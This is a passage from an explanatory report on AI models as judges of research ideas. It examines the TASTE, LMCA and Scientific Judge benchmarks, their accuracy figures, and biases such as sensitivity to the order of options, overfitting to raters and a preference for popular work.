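| Kimi K3 | 59 | 66 | 33 | 53 |
| Grok 4.5 | 58 | 57 | 28 | 50 |
| Opus 4.8 | 55 | 59 | 33 | 44 |
| Opus 5 | 51 | 52 | 22 | 39 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 48 | 49 | 28 | 50 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 41 | 47 | 22 | 56 |
| Other researchers | 77 | 76 | 82 | – |

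*Pairwise accuracy in per cent for seven of the 19 models, from Baig and colleagues. The models saw the questions in the column for different questions.*

The 19 models average 52%. Each score has a confidence interval of about ten points either way, so the ranking means little. Only Fable 5's score is distinguishable from chance, and only narrowly. Even that could be luck, because if 19 models guessed independently on 92 pairs, the best would score about 60% on average.

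Fable 5's accuracy rose with reasoning effort, which is some evidence that it was doing more than guessing. It rose from 48% at low effort to 60% at maximum effort, and from 46% to 58% when the model scored proposals one at a time. No other model improved with effort in both set-ups. Fable 5 was also right on 62% of the 52 pairs that remain when the four most common proposals are removed. These results share many of the same pairs, so they don't independently confirm each other.

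The main prompt asked the models to predict which proposal a particular researcher had scored higher, not which they thought was better. When the team asked for the models' own judgement instead, Fable 5 stayed at 60%, but Opus 5 went from 51% to 62%. A laboratory filtering proposals would probably ask for the model's own judgement, so for some models the main results could be a poor guide to how well that would work.

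Readers of the study also objected to the comparison with people, because the researchers had discussed the proposals before giving the scores that became labels, while the models had no discussion. Baig and colleagues agreed that it would be fairer to conclude that models do worse than pairs of researchers after a discussion. They had not given the models a simulated discussion because they expected a capable reasoning model to use the same effort better by thinking alone, but they did not test this. Another reader pointed out that the researchers spent only about ten minutes on each proposal and that the models could not search the web. The researchers and the models might both do better with more time and information.

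### Sensitivity to order

Swapping the order of the two proposals changed Qwen3.7-Max's probability by 25 percentage points on average, the most of any model. Repeating the prompt in the same order changed it by 16 points, so randomness explains much of the change. Fable 5's probability changed by 4 points in both cases.

Baig and colleagues found that the models most affected by the order of the proposals tended to be less accurate (a correlation of −0.46), even though averaging over both orders should cancel a steady preference for one position. They name this order effect as one of two main causes of the models' errors. It may be more a symptom than a cause, since a model without a strong preference between two proposals would often be wrong, and its choice would change easily with their order.

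### Answering the question too well

The other cause is clearer. Fable 5 chose correctly on 69% of pairs from different questions, which is not far below the researchers' accuracy. On the 18 pairs where both proposals answered the same question and the model could see it, its accuracy fell to 31%. That is a very small sample, but 16 of the 19 models scored below 50% on it.

The models' explanations suggest why. Baig and colleagues had Fable 5 classify these explanations. In 42% of choices between proposals for the same question, the main reason given was how well each proposal answered the question, compared with 5% of choices between proposals for different questions. Both the models and the researchers were instructed not to judge on this basis. When the team hid the question, the accuracy of five leading models rose by an average of 17 points on same-question pairs and did not change on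 the other pairs.

Scores well below 50% mean that the researchers usually preferred the proposal the models thought less responsive. Ignoring the instruction would only explain scores near 50%. Perhaps a proposal that follows a question closely is the most obvious response to it, and so the least interesting to an expert. In the jailbreak discussion, the researcher who found the simple proposal unoriginal complained that it was "just executing the prompt".

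This failure matters for automated alignment research because a laboratory would often use a judge this way, asking agents for ideas on a problem and then choosing among the answers. Hiding the problem from the judge is easy, but it brought Fable 5 only to 47%, which is no better than guessing. The effect also resembles one part of fashionability, since a proposal can gain from repeating the terms of the question, much as it can from a fashionable framing, without being any sounder or more important.

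### What models count as important

In an appendix on bias, Baig and colleagues examined which qualities lay behind the models' choices. They asked five models, in separate prompts, which proposal in a pair was more important, more tractable and more novel. The prompts defined importance and novelty much as above, and the more tractable project as the one two competent people were more likely to finish in four months. The models answered each question with a number from 0 to 1. The team then correlated each model's ratings with its own choices in the main test and with the researchers' labels.

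| | Importance and model's choice | Importance and label | Novelty and model's choice | Novelty and label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 | 0.75 | 0.23 | 0.12 | 0.36 |
| Opus 5 | 0.83 | 0.07 | −0.22 | 0.39 |
| Opus 4.8 | 0.74 | 0.09 | −0.04 | 0.51 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.56 | 0.07 | −0.01 | 0.36 |
| Kimi K3 | 0.70 | 0.18 | 0.03 | 0.40 |

*Correlations between models' ratings of a quality and the choices of models and researchers, from Baig and colleagues.*

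The models mostly chose the proposal they considered more important, but their judgments of importance barely predicted which proposals the researchers preferred. Their novelty ratings predicted the researchers' preferences fairly well but had almost no effect on the models' choices.

A correlation of 0.4 corresponds very roughly to picking the preferred proposal in two out of three pairs, so a judge that always chose the proposal it found more novel might have beaten Fable 5's 60%. But with 92 overlapping pairs, each correlation is uncertain by at least 0.2 either way, and a rule chosen after seeing the results usually does worse on new data.

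Models and researchers both tended to choose projects that the models rated as harder to finish, and to a similar degree. The tractability ratings correlated negatively with the models' choices (−0.28 to −0.44) and with the researchers' labels (−0.29 to −0.42).

These researchers favoured novel proposals, whereas the medical researchers in the endocrine disease experiment marked the most novel ones down. One possible reason is that a single model wrote all the proposals in TASTE, and the lowest novelty score was for a typical idea from a language model. A high novelty rating may therefore mostly identify proposals that didn't seem typical of a language model. In a pool of human proposals, some of them strange, novelty might predict preferences much less well or even count against a proposal.

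The importance ratings are harder to interpret. A model may prefer a proposal because it seems important, or rate it as important because the model already prefers it. The choices in the main test were also predictions about a researcher, so a high correlation may partly mean that the models expected researchers to care most about importance. If the ratings did drive the choices, they are where a bias toward popular topics could most easily arise, since the models have read more about those topics. But nobody has tested whether the models rated popular topics as more important, and the ratings could be wrong for other reasons.

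### Copying the raters' favourite techniques

Baig and colleagues tested whether examples of expert judgement would make the models better judges. They gave the models the researchers' scores and comments on 30 questions and tested them on pairs from other questions. Kimi K3's score rose from 59% to 66%, the highest in any version of the test, and GPT-5.6 Sol's rose from 48% to 54%, but Opus 5's fell from 51% to 41%.

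The models' explanations show that they often used the examples to learn which techniques a particular researcher liked. In one explanation, the model described a researcher as a cautious scorer who marked down projects that relied on synthetic data and reserved high scores for security measurements on real software and work on model organisms. It then chose the proposal that better matched this profile. Baig and colleagues regard this as overfitting, because a judge with good general taste would consider whether the project was feasible or would help make AI safe.

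The prompt had told the models to predict that researcher's taste, not their own, and a person's favourite techniques are reasonable evidence of what that person will choose. Still, this is one way a judge can pick up the fashions of the people who supplied its labels. The team could see the shortcut because the models wrote down their reasons, but it would be harder to spot in a reward model.

### Topics, vocabulary and the source of the labels

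TASTE is the closest test so far of how well AI judges choose among safety proposals, but it provides little evidence on whether they favour fashionable ones, because the proposals differ so little in fashionability. Opus 4.6 had instructions to avoid buzzwords and sales talk, and a list of words not to use, including "systematic" and "taxonomy". The proposals also hardly varied in length or layout. There were therefore few chances to detect a judge's bias towards jargon or polish.

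TASTE also has few neglected topics to compare with popular ones. The original 93 proposals came from areas that several leading safety groups were already working on, and the prompts excluded collusion between AI systems and most work on the internal mechanisms of models. The agent that made the final selection favoured proposals that resembled the human ones, which Baig and colleagues say made the results less novel. TASTE has no edit test or matched comparison, so it can show that a judge disagrees with researchers but seldom why.

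The selection may also have made the test unusually hard for models. Opus 4.6 had already rejected three in four proposals, probably including many that other models would also have found weak. A judge that can't rank the remaining proposals could still help sort the original 80.

The labels represent an even narrower range of opinion than the two institutions suggest. Only six of the ten researchers supplied labels, because the other four never combined strong confidence with a large enough difference in scores. Two of the six supplied 65 of the 92 labels. Other researchers usually agreed with them, so the labels don't just reflect personal quirks. But all ten researchers came from MATS or Constellation, so some of that agreement may reflect tastes that the two places share. Nobody carried out the proposals to see which would produce useful results.

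Models wrote every proposal in TASTE, so it also doesn't show how a judge would compare human and AI work. *IdeaTaste* (2026) suggests that this comparison could be harder. Models wrote proposals from the literature available in 2025, and experts, without knowing which were which, compared them with papers researchers published in 2026. The AI proposals came closest to the human work in presentation and fell furthest behind in expected success. A judge that gave too much weight to presentation would therefore underestimate the difference.

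Baig and colleagues tried a small version of this comparison with human judges. In December 2025 they chose two of 40 AI-written proposals, made small changes to the style, and submitted them to the real selection for the fellowship. Nobody noticed that a model had written them. One came 37th out of 74 and the other came last. The team had considered both among the best of the 40, so even experienced people can choose quite differently from a selection committee.

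### Newer models

Opus 5, from July 2026, appears to be the newest model with a published TASTE score. Newer models have scores on related tests, but the results depend on what each test measures.

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) gave models eight machine-learning problems with measurable outcomes. The model being tested designed the experiments and interpreted the results, while a separate coding agent did the programming. The best human experts needed 2.3 times as much computing time as Claude Opus 5.5 to reach the same scores (95% interval 1.15 to 4.37). This is a strong result about designing experiments, but the problems were given in advance and feedback came quickly. A judge of alignment proposals has to decide which problem is worth working on, usually before there are any results.

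*rTaste* (Kanke, 2026) came closer to that situation. Six models, including Opus 5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, read recent papers on language processing, proposed five small follow-up experiments for each, and ranked them before anyone ran them. Another agent then attempted all the experiments, and three AI auditors rated the results. A model's top-ranked experiment was the auditors' favourite more often than a random pick would have been, but there was no evidence that it was a better choice than the experiment the model had written down first. Because the auditors were also AIs, they may share some of the models' blind spots.

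*Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?* (Hall and Myers, 2026) found a similar split in political economy. The newest models designed better studies than those a leading political scientist had published, but mostly failed to choose better questions. Both this test and *TasteVal* measure how well models produce research ideas or experiments, which is a different skill from judging other people's. The results suggest that a model released since July might do better on TASTE at recognising a good experimental approach, but they give less reason to expect it to be better at recognising which problems matter.

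## LMCA: AI judges rate conceptual arguments

The researchers in TASTE often disagreed because they weighed importance, novelty and feasibility differently. LMCA (Language Model Conceptual Argumentation), a test built by a team at Redwood Research with Anthropic, avoids most of these differences by narrowing the task. A judge reads an argument and one objection to it, then rates how much the objection weakens the argument.

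### Why the team rates arguments and not conclusions

*A dataset of rated conceptual arguments* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2026) defines a question as conceptual if nobody can realistically find out the true answer, no accepted method would settle it, and people can still make progress by debating arguments. Examples include whether humans have free will and many questions about AI safety strategy.

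Without an answer key, nobody can grade a judge's conclusions on such questions. Cooper and colleagues think that individual arguments are easier to assess, especially when the context is clear. Suppose Alice defends utilitarianism, the view that people should do whatever produces the most welfare, and Bob objects that it breaks down when the amounts of welfare are infinite. People who disagree about utilitarianism can still agree that Bob has a solid point if Alice said nothing about infinite cases, and that his point is nearly irrelevant if she explicitly excluded them.

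The team's ratings give this idea some support. Four to six people independently rated 52 objections and then spent seven or eight hours discussing them. Afterwards, they agreed closely on the strength of one objection even though they held opposite views about whether its conclusion was true.

### What the ratings measure

Each item in LMCA consists of a position text, a critique that argues against it, and at least one expert's ratings. *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2026) reports that the dataset had 560 position texts, 1,461 critiques and 2,140 ratings by August 2026. Emery Cooper rated all but 16 of the critiques. The positions range from one line to long essays, on topics including ethics, politics, decision theory and AI safety. One rating took between several minutes and more than half an hour, according to the announcement of an early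 release, *Conceptual reasoning dataset v0.1 available*. Only a small minority of the items in that release were about AI safety or decision theory, though the team planned to add more.

Raters give each critique seven scores from 0 to 1. Centrality is how much weaker the position would be if the claims under attack were false, and strength is how far the critique refutes those claims. Multiplying the two gives the share of the position that the critique refutes. For example, if half of a position depends on a claim, and a critique makes that claim half as believable, the critique refutes a quarter of the position (0.5 × 0.5). The other scores cover correctness, clarity, dead weight (material that adds nothing to the argument), whether the critique keeps to a single issue, and overall quality. For the overall score, raters start from centrality times strength and adjust for things like errors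 and insight.

The rubric gives little weight to presentation. Insight and good writing together might raise a middling critique from 0.5 to 0.6. A critique gains no strength from pointing out that most philosophers reject a view, and a complaint that the position ignores "nuanced complexities" counts as dead weight unless the critique names them. Novelty doesn't count either, because raters have to score each critique as if they had never heard the objection before. They also don't consider whether the position was worth discussing. LMCA therefore tests whether a judge can recognise soundness, but barely tests whether it can recognise importance.

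One position text contains a supposed derivation of a moral conclusion from purely factual premises: Aunt Dahlia believes that Bertie ought to marry Madeline; all of Aunt Dahlia's beliefs are true; therefore Bertie ought to marry Madeline. One critique is that the first premise already contains an "ought". This is a mistake, because the premise is only about what somebody believes. Three raters gave the critique overall scores of 0, 0 and 0.05. Another critique is aimed at the second premise, which implies that people ought to do whatever Aunt Dahlia thinks they ought to do. The same raters scored this critique between 0.95 and 1.

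Claude Opus 4, a model from 2025, gave the mistaken critique 0.9 and described the supposed error as a "well-known fallacy". Cooper and colleagues consider this a fairly typical failure, in which a model reaches the wrong verdict without much thought. It may also reflect a bias towards fashionable ideas. Relying on hidden moral premises is a standard objection to arguments like this one, so the critique sounds right to a reader who recognises the objection but doesn't check whether it applies.

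### How closely models match the raters

Epoch AI explains that the LMCA score is the correlation between a model's overall ratings and the average of the experts' overall ratings, multiplied by 100. A model that rates every critique 0.2 too high loses no points, because adding a constant doesn't change the correlation. Because human ratings are noisy, the team estimates that even an ideal judge would score about 85.

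If this ceiling works like the one for the NeurIPS committees, two equally reliable sets of ratings would correlate at about 0.72 (0.85 squared), compared with 0.586 for the committees. Part of the difference is probably because many LMCA critiques are plainly bad, and people agree more easily about those. The average overall score in an early version was only a little over 0.3.

The Conceptual Reasoning Index gives LMCA a weight of 60% and two other tests, ACCoRD and DTBench, 20% each. ACCoRD checks whether a model's stated beliefs and preferences are consistent, for example whether it ever rates "A and B" as more likely than A alone. DTBench has 407 multiple-choice questions about decisions in which others can predict what an agent will do, or in which the agent deals with near copies of itself.

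In August 2026 Claude Opus 5 had the highest score on the index, 73.6, against an estimated ceiling of 91. Cooper and colleagues report that Claude Fable 5 answered 98% of the DTBench questions correctly, but that the best models were still well below the ceiling on LMCA and ACCoRD. Opus 5 must have scored at least 56 on LMCA, since it would have needed that to reach its total even with full marks on the other two tests, and at most in the mid-80s. Scores had been rising steadily since late 2024, and the team loosely expected LMCA to start saturating around August 2027. Newer models may already be closer to the ceiling.

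The team also uses a ranking error, which compares critiques of the same position. The penalty for each pair is zero if the judge puts the two critiques in the same order as the expert, the difference between the expert's two ratings if it reverses them, and half that difference if it ties them. Suppose an expert rated three critiques 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1, and a judge swaps the top two. The penalty for that pair is 0.4 and the other two pairs are correct, so the average error for this position is 0.4 ÷ 3, or about 0.13. The overall ranking error is the average over all positions.

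On the 2025 version of the dataset, guessing gave an error of 0.173, and GPT-5, the best model then, had an error of 0.080. GPT-5's error is equivalent to ordering roughly 77% of pairs correctly, if each pair is weighted by the gap between its ratings. The much newer Fable 5 scored only 60% on TASTE, but TASTE's proposals had already passed a quality filter.

### Training a judge on expert ratings

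In August 2026 the team used LMCA to train a fairly small model, Qwen 3.6-27B, as a judge. *Training a Conceptual Reasoning Judge* presents this as a step towards reward models for conceptual reasoning.

Judges on LMCA normally write out their reasoning before giving a rating, but the rating varies between attempts, so the team has to average several. Written reasoning also makes training harder, because the experts gave many scores but few explanations. The team therefore asked for a single digit from 0 to 9 instead of written reasoning. Before a language model writes a digit, it assigns a probability to each possible one, and the team used these probabilities to calculate a weighted average, which is the same every time for a given critique. If the model assigns 60% to 7, 30% to 8 and 10% to 2, the rating is 6.8.

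Without reasoning, Qwen's ranking error rose slightly, from 0.100 to 0.108. Claude Opus 4.8's rose more, from 0.050 to 0.065, although the team could only approximate the digit method for that model. In 2025, Cooper and colleagues found that extra reasoning made little difference to how well models judged critiques, so reasoning may be starting to help more as models improve.

The team then trained Qwen to put most of its probability on the digit closest to the expert's rating, and less on digits further away. Training on the average alone would have let the model match a rating of 0.5 in a useless way, by splitting its probability between the lowest and highest digits. Spreading the target over neighbouring digits also penalises near misses only slightly, which makes sense when the expert's rating is itself uncertain.

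The team split the data into training and test sets in five ways and trained a separate judge on each split, making three passes through the training data. The ranking error on the test critiques fell in all five cases. Training closed about half of the gap between Qwen and Opus 4.8, and the trained judge often did as well as Claude Sonnet 4.5. On one split, the team also trained a judge for twelve passes, using only 262 rated critiques. The error there was 0.111 before training, 0.076 after three passes and 0.053 after twelve.

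### Weak critiques with high scores

Most of the improvement came from critiques that the expert considered very weak. The table covers the critiques in one of the five test sets that the expert rated 0.1 or less.

| Written by | Critiques | Average score before training | Scored 0.9 or more before training | Scored 0.9 or more after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Models | 58 | 0.72 | 29% | 0% |
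| People | 42 | 0.62 | 10% | 0% |

*Scores that Qwen 3.6-27B gave to very weak critiques, from* *Training a Conceptual Reasoning Judge*.

Before training, Qwen was about three times as likely to give a bad critique a very high score if a model rather than a person had written it. Presentation could explain this, since models tend to write fluently and confidently, and a judge might mistake that for quality. But the percentages represent only about 17 critiques by models and four by people. The gap of 20 percentage points is probably not due to chance, but it could plausibly be from 5 to 35.

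Authorship seems to explain only a small part of the overrating. Qwen gave weak critiques by people an average of 0.62, when the expert had given them 0.1 at most. Weak critiques by models averaged 0.10 higher than those by people. The rest of the overrating may have occurred because Qwen failed to notice that the objections didn't work.

*Training a Conceptual Reasoning Judge* also offers another possible explanation for the gap between the two groups, which is that it may come from how the critiques were selected. Before adding model-written critiques to LMCA, the team had AI judges rate a large number of them, then picked mainly from those on which the best judges disagreed, along with some that the judges had rated highly. If models wrote 1,000 weak critiques, the judges overrated 50 of them through ordinary mistakes, and the team mostly kept critiques like those 50, the weak model-written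 critiques in the dataset would be unusually good at fooling judges, whatever their style.

The team considers this effect fairly weak because it didn't choose the critiques to fool Qwen in particular. But the effect could be stronger if judges share their mistakes, and Lukassen and colleagues found that different judges tended to change their verdicts on the same prompts. Researchers could separate the two explanations by testing Qwen on weak model-written critiques that no judge had filtered, or by rewriting the human critiques in a typical model's style.

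After training, Qwen gave none of the 100 weak critiques a score of 0.9 or more. Its ranking error also fell. Merely becoming stricter with everything would have lowered the scores but left the critiques in the same order, so the training must have taught Qwen to tell better critiques from worse ones, although not necessarily by following the arguments.

Cooper and colleagues warn that a judge could do well on LMCA by recognizing who wrote a critique. Critiques by models are mostly weak, while long ones by the team, which have a distinctive style, are almost always strong. A judge that learned this pattern would go from favoring model prose to disliking it. Such a judge would be of little use in automated alignment research, where models may write all of the work and the judge has to find the good parts.

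Testing judges only on critiques written by people prevents them from scoring better by recognising model prose. *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents* (2026) used a version of LMCA with 763 such critiques of 287 positions. A judge could still score better on it by recognising the team's own style.

### Rewrites and translations

The team used a form of edit test to check whether Qwen had just learned stylistic features of the training data, testing it on rewritten critiques and on translations into Mandarin. The trained judge kept its advantage over the untrained one on the rewrites. Both judges gave the rewrites ratings extremely close to those they gave the originals, so the untrained judge's high scores for weak critiques can't have depended much on their exact wording.

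The Mandarin results were less clear. Most critiques got ratings similar to those for the English text, but in two of the five divisions the trained judge did worse than the untrained one. The team suspects it stopped training too early. It tried twelve passes in only one division, where the error on Mandarin critiques fell from 0.098 before training to 0.055, almost as low as in English.

These tests make it unlikely that the judge improved by memorising particular phrases, and the translations add some evidence against a preference for English vocabulary. But other cues can remain after a rewrite, which usually preserves a critique's length and may preserve its confident tone. A translation into Mandarin will normally also keep the critique's structure, such as four points with an example for each.

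If a judge's ratings stay the same when a critique is paraphrased or translated, that is good evidence against a bias towards fashionable vocabulary, but almost none against a bias towards fashionable ideas, because the ideas are still there in the new wording. Suppose a position text claims only that AI reviewers read papers faster than people do, and a critique replies that the AI might be deceptively aligned, meaning that it only pretends to share its developers' aims. The critique should get a centrality close to 0, because deceptive alignment has no bearing on reading speed. A judge that had learned to associate deceptive alignment with good safety arguments might still rate the critique highly, and it would rate a paraphrase or translation just as highly.

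Researchers could test for this by attaching the same popular objection to some positions that it damages and others that it doesn't. A judge that follows the argument should rate the two cases very differently. The mistaken critique of the Aunt Dahlia argument is a little like this test, and Opus 4 failed on it.

### Learning one rater's taste

At least half of the critiques in LMCA have only one rating, nearly always Cooper's. A judge trained on these ratings can learn any biases Cooper has, and testing it on new critiques would not reveal them, because Cooper rated those too. After twelve passes through its training data, Qwen reproduced the ratings there almost perfectly, so it could have learned personal preferences along with general standards.

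The overlapping ratings are fairly reassuring. Three other members of the team each rated between 103 and 209 of the same critiques. Their ratings differed from Cooper's first ratings by 0.14 to 0.16 on average, on a measure that combines the overall score with the more specific ones and where 0 means identical ratings. GPT-5 differed by 0.20 to 0.21 on the same critiques. Some of the human disagreement was error rather than taste. On the 52 critiques that the group discussed, Cooper's first ratings differed from the group's final average by 0.123. Cooper then rechecked most of them before seeing anyone else's, and the difference fell to 0.077.

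Some differences remained. One position text argues that poverty doesn't make people less free, because only interference by others can do that. The critique compares somebody born without legs with somebody whose government removed theirs at birth, and argues that it is odd to call only the second person unfree to walk. Three raters gave the critique 0.70, 0.70 and 0.78, while Cooper gave it 0.35. Discussion didn't settle their disagreement about how compelling the example was. A judge trained on Cooper's ratings would learn to give low ratings to arguments like this one, although most of the group found it fairly strong.

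The raters also work closely together, so their agreement may partly reflect shared taste, as with the researchers in TASTE. They weren't told who wrote each critique, but Cooper and colleagues acknowledge that it was often obvious when a model had written one. If the raters were a little too harsh on prose that sounded like a chatbot, the judge would learn the same bias from them.

*Towards a Perspectivist Turn in Argument Quality Assessment* (2025), a survey of argument quality datasets, highlights those that keep each person's ratings separate, since developers can use them to model different points of view. LMCA keeps each person's ratings separate, and also keeps the ratings that people later revised. Researchers could therefore train a judge on Cooper's ratings alone, then compare its ratings of new critiques with those from Cooper and the other raters. If training moved the judge's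 ratings much closer to Cooper's than to the others', it would have learned some of Cooper's taste. *Training a Conceptual Reasoning Judge* reports no such comparison, and including raters from outside the group would make the test stronger.

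## Scientific Judge: a reward model trained on citations

Unlike the LMCA ratings, which came mostly from one person, citations reflect the choices of many researchers and are far more plentiful. *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste* (Tong, Li et al., 2026) used citations to train a judge of research called Scientific Judge, then used a version of that judge to train a second model, Scientific Thinker, to propose ideas.

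The Scientific Judge paper defines scientific taste as the ability to judge and propose ideas with the potential for long-term impact. A paper's impact is the total number of citations it is expected to receive after publication. This definition leaves out soundness, so a false result that is widely cited has a high impact.

### How the judge learned

Tong and colleagues started with 2.1 million papers posted on the preprint site arXiv up to 2024. They paired papers from the same subfield and about the same date, and labelled the one with more citations as better. They kept a pair only if the difference was at least eight citations and at least 30% of the higher count. For example, a pair with 100 and 80 citations would not qualify, because the difference is only 20% of the higher count. This produced 720,341 pairs, 83% from physics and 10% from computer science.

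The judge reads the two titles, abstracts and publication dates. The prompt asks it to "determine which paper has a higher citation count" and doesn't mention quality. For each pair, the model writes eight answers, each with some reasoning and a final choice of A or B. The reward for answer *i* is:

> rᵢ = 1 if the choice matches the label, and 0 if it does not

The training method then compares each answer with the others for the same pair:

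> advantage of answer i = (rᵢ − mean of the eight rewards) ÷ standard deviation of the eight rewards

If six of the eight answers are right, each right answer has an advantage of about 0.58 and each wrong one about −1.73. Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and the others less likely, with a penalty for moving too far from the original model. If all eight answers are right, they all get the same reward, so the model learns nothing from that pair. The reward depends only on the final letter, so an argument about a paper's methods gets the same reward as one about its fame if both lead to the same choice.

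### How well it predicts

In testing, the judge sees each pair twice, with the order reversed the second time, and must be right both times to score. Random guessing would therefore score 25%, and always choosing the first paper would score zero. The table shows the results for the largest Qwen3 version, which has 30 billion parameters (numbers adjusted during training).

| Label | Pairs | Before training | After training |
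|---|---|---|---|
| Citations, main test | 1,000 | 69.7 | 82.7 |
| Citations, papers from 2025 | 904 | 71.7 | 83.1 |
| Citations, biology preprints | 160 | 65.0 | 70.6 |
| ICLR review scores | 611 | 76.8 | 88.5 |
| Online attention | 599 | 78.1 | 86.3 |

*Percentage of pairs that the 30B judge got right in both orders, from Tong and colleagues.*

GPT-5.4 Thinking, a much more general model with no special training on citations, scored 81.6% on the main test. With 1,000 pairs, each score is uncertain by more than two points either way, so it effectively tied with Scientific Judge. Scientific Judge did better in physics (81% against 77%), where most of its training pairs came from, and GPT-5.4 did better in computer science (88% against 84%), which is closer to alignment research. A strong general model has evidently already learned a good deal about what gets cited. This could influence an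 ordinary prompted judge too, even when it is prompted to assess quality.

Some of the improvement from training may be greater consistency. An untrained model gets no credit for a pair if swapping the papers changes its answer. This probably happened very often with the smallest models, since one with 1.5 billion parameters scored 5% before training and 62% afterwards. Tong and colleagues don't report separate scores for the pairs a model judged consistently, so it's hard to tell how much better the judges became at comparing papers.

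The judge didn't just remember which papers had become famous, because its accuracy still rose from 70% to 81% on 194 pairs of papers from September to December 2025, after the original 30B model was released. But Tong and colleagues collected the citation counts for the 2025 papers in July 2026, when the oldest was about 18 months old. Wang and colleagues found that highly novel papers were more likely than others to become top-cited only from the fourth year onwards. The test on new papers therefore measures early popularity, although the definition of taste refers to long-term impact.

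The ICLR pairs behind the 88.5% score were much easier to judge than the NeurIPS papers, on which a second human committee would score about 70%. Tong and colleagues removed ICLR papers whose reviewers disagreed or lacked confidence, then kept only the top and bottom tenth by average score. The median gap within a pair was 6.1 points on a scale from 1 to 10. One pair matched a paper on the logical power of graph neural networks, which averaged 10, with a paper on building a list of emotional words in Amharic, which averaged 0.

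The attention scores come from Altmetric, which tracks mentions in news stories, social media, blogs, patents and policy documents. Tong and colleagues acknowledge that these scores measure attention rather than scientific quality, but they count the judge's success on them as evidence that its judgement generalises. The judge could equally have learned what attracts attention. Important work also attracts attention, so the result doesn't establish which explanation is right, but we would expect a judge that favours fashionable work to do well on this test.

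### Citation momentum and brand power

One of the judge's published explanations compares two papers from July 2025. The first introduced GSPO, a reinforcement-learning algorithm, and the second introduced Self-Foveate, a method for generating training instructions. The judge correctly chose GSPO. Its reasons included GSPO's link to Qwen3, a major family of models, and the many people working on reinforcement learning. Under the heading "Citation Momentum", the explanation also listed the GSPO paper's head start of a week.

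Another of the judge's reasons was about importance: a core algorithm tends to stay in use, while methods for producing data are soon replaced. But the judge also treated the abstract's description of GSPO as "stable, efficient, and performant" as a sign that GSPO solved a real problem. Its reasoning did not address whether the experiments supported that description, which it could hardly have checked from an abstract.

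In another case, the judge compared a report on the language model Kimi k1.5 with a paper that used formal proofs to verify a learning method. It called the second paper "rigorous and valuable" but correctly chose the Kimi report, because the report addressed a trending topic and claimed to match OpenAI's o1. Tong and colleagues praise the judge for tracking attention "rather than overvaluing technical rigor in a niche subfield". When the judge assessed a report on Google's Gemini 2.5, its reasons included "brand power".

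These reasons are appropriate because the prompt asks about citations, which popularity helps to predict. The problem is calling the resulting ability "taste". A laboratory that wanted to know which of two alignment proposals was better would instead get a prediction of which would be cited more.

One of the judge's mistakes shows the difference clearly. It compared a new benchmark for detecting unfamiliar inputs with an overview of YOLOv11, the latest version of an image-recognition system. The judge's output described YOLOv11 as highly popular, but it chose the benchmark because that paper offered a new method and a thorough evaluation, while the overview only described someone else's model. The overview had more citations, so the judge's choice counted as wrong. In training, a pair like this would have taught it to give more weight to popularity.

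These examples show that the judge can put popularity ahead of rigour, but Tong and colleagues chose them, so they don't show how often it does. A model's written reasons are also not always what determined its answer.

### What the controls rule out

Matching papers by subfield and date removes some crude advantages, such as the extra time an older paper has had to collect citations, but it doesn't remove the advantage of working on a popular topic. Suppose researchers publish 500 papers a year on one topic and 50 on another in the same subfield. If two papers are each cited by 2% of the new papers on their topic, the one on the popular topic gets 10 citations a year and the other gets 1. The two are equally useful to people working on their topics, yet the pair passes both thresholds and trains the judge to prefer the popular topic.

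Tong and colleagues ran two matched comparisons to see whether simple cues like this explained the judge's success. The first used 541 pairs in which both papers were linked to the same computer scientist and came from the same subfield and the same three months. The second used 245 pairs on similar topics. They had a model turn each paper's title and abstract into a list of numbers, and required the two lists in a pair to have a similarity of at least 0.70 out of a maximum of 1.

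Training improved accuracy by 8.3 to 11.8 points in these tests, so the improvement can't come entirely from recognising prestigious authors or broad topics. The gains were smaller than on the main test, where the same two models gained 13 and 19 points. Perhaps authorship and topic explained part of the original gain, or perhaps the matched pairs were harder.

The controls don't remove several parts of fashionability. Of two papers on the same general topic, only one may be tied to a famous model, use the current vocabulary or have a memorable name. The comparison also measures only what training added, so if the original model already favoured popular work, that preference could remain without affecting the gain.

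A more basic limitation is that both tests still use citation counts as the label. They show that the judge can predict which of two similar papers will get more citations, but the less cited paper may be the better one. Testing whether the judge can pick the better paper requires pairs matched on topic where independent evidence, such as a replication, shows which paper is sounder.

### Training a model to win the judge's approval

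Scientific Thinker reads the title and abstract of a highly cited paper from 2025 and writes a title and abstract for a follow-up. Tong and colleagues trained two versions on 4,000 such papers. For each paper, the model writes eight ideas, and a smaller Scientific Judge, with 4 billion parameters, compares every idea with every other. That takes 28 comparisons. The reward is the share of its comparisons that an idea wins:

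> rᵢ = [1 ÷ (G − 1)] × Σ s(i, j), added up over every other idea j

Here G is the number of ideas, and s(i, j) is 1 if idea *i* beats idea *j* and 0 if it loses. An idea that wins five of its seven comparisons gets a reward of 5/7. The rest of training works as it did for the judge.

Three other language models, GPT-5.2, GLM-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, compared each Thinker's ideas with those of the same model before training and decided by majority vote which were better. The larger Thinker's ideas won in 81.5% of cases and the smaller Thinker's in 76.5%. These rates were almost the same for papers from later in the year.

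Much of this improvement didn't depend on training the judge on citations. When an untrained model ran the tournament, the larger Thinker still won 73.0% of the time, compared with 81.5% when Scientific Judge ran it. For the later papers, the figures were 70.5% and 83.0%. A Thinker that hadn't improved would win 50% of the time, so the judge's training accounts for about a quarter of the larger Thinker's gain on the first set of papers and nearly two-fifths on the later ones. The tournament itself accounts for the rest.

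Tong and colleagues also compared the larger Thinker's ideas with ideas from the three voting models. The Thinker's ideas won 61.0% of the time against GPT-5.2's, 58.5% against GLM-5's and 43.0% against Gemini 3 Pro's. They won 54.2% of the time on average, up from 30.3% before training. If the voters favoured their own ideas, as judges often do, these figures understate the Thinker's win rates.

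A more serious problem affects all the win rates. The voters got the same prompt as the tournament judge, which asked which "paper" would have more citations. The Thinker was therefore trained to satisfy one model's predictions of what gets cited, then evaluated by three models whose predictions are probably similar. Tong and colleagues defend the vote by pointing out that it picks the more cited of two real papers 84.4% of the time. But that accuracy may not carry over to the Thinker's "papers", because real papers describe experiments that somebody carried out.

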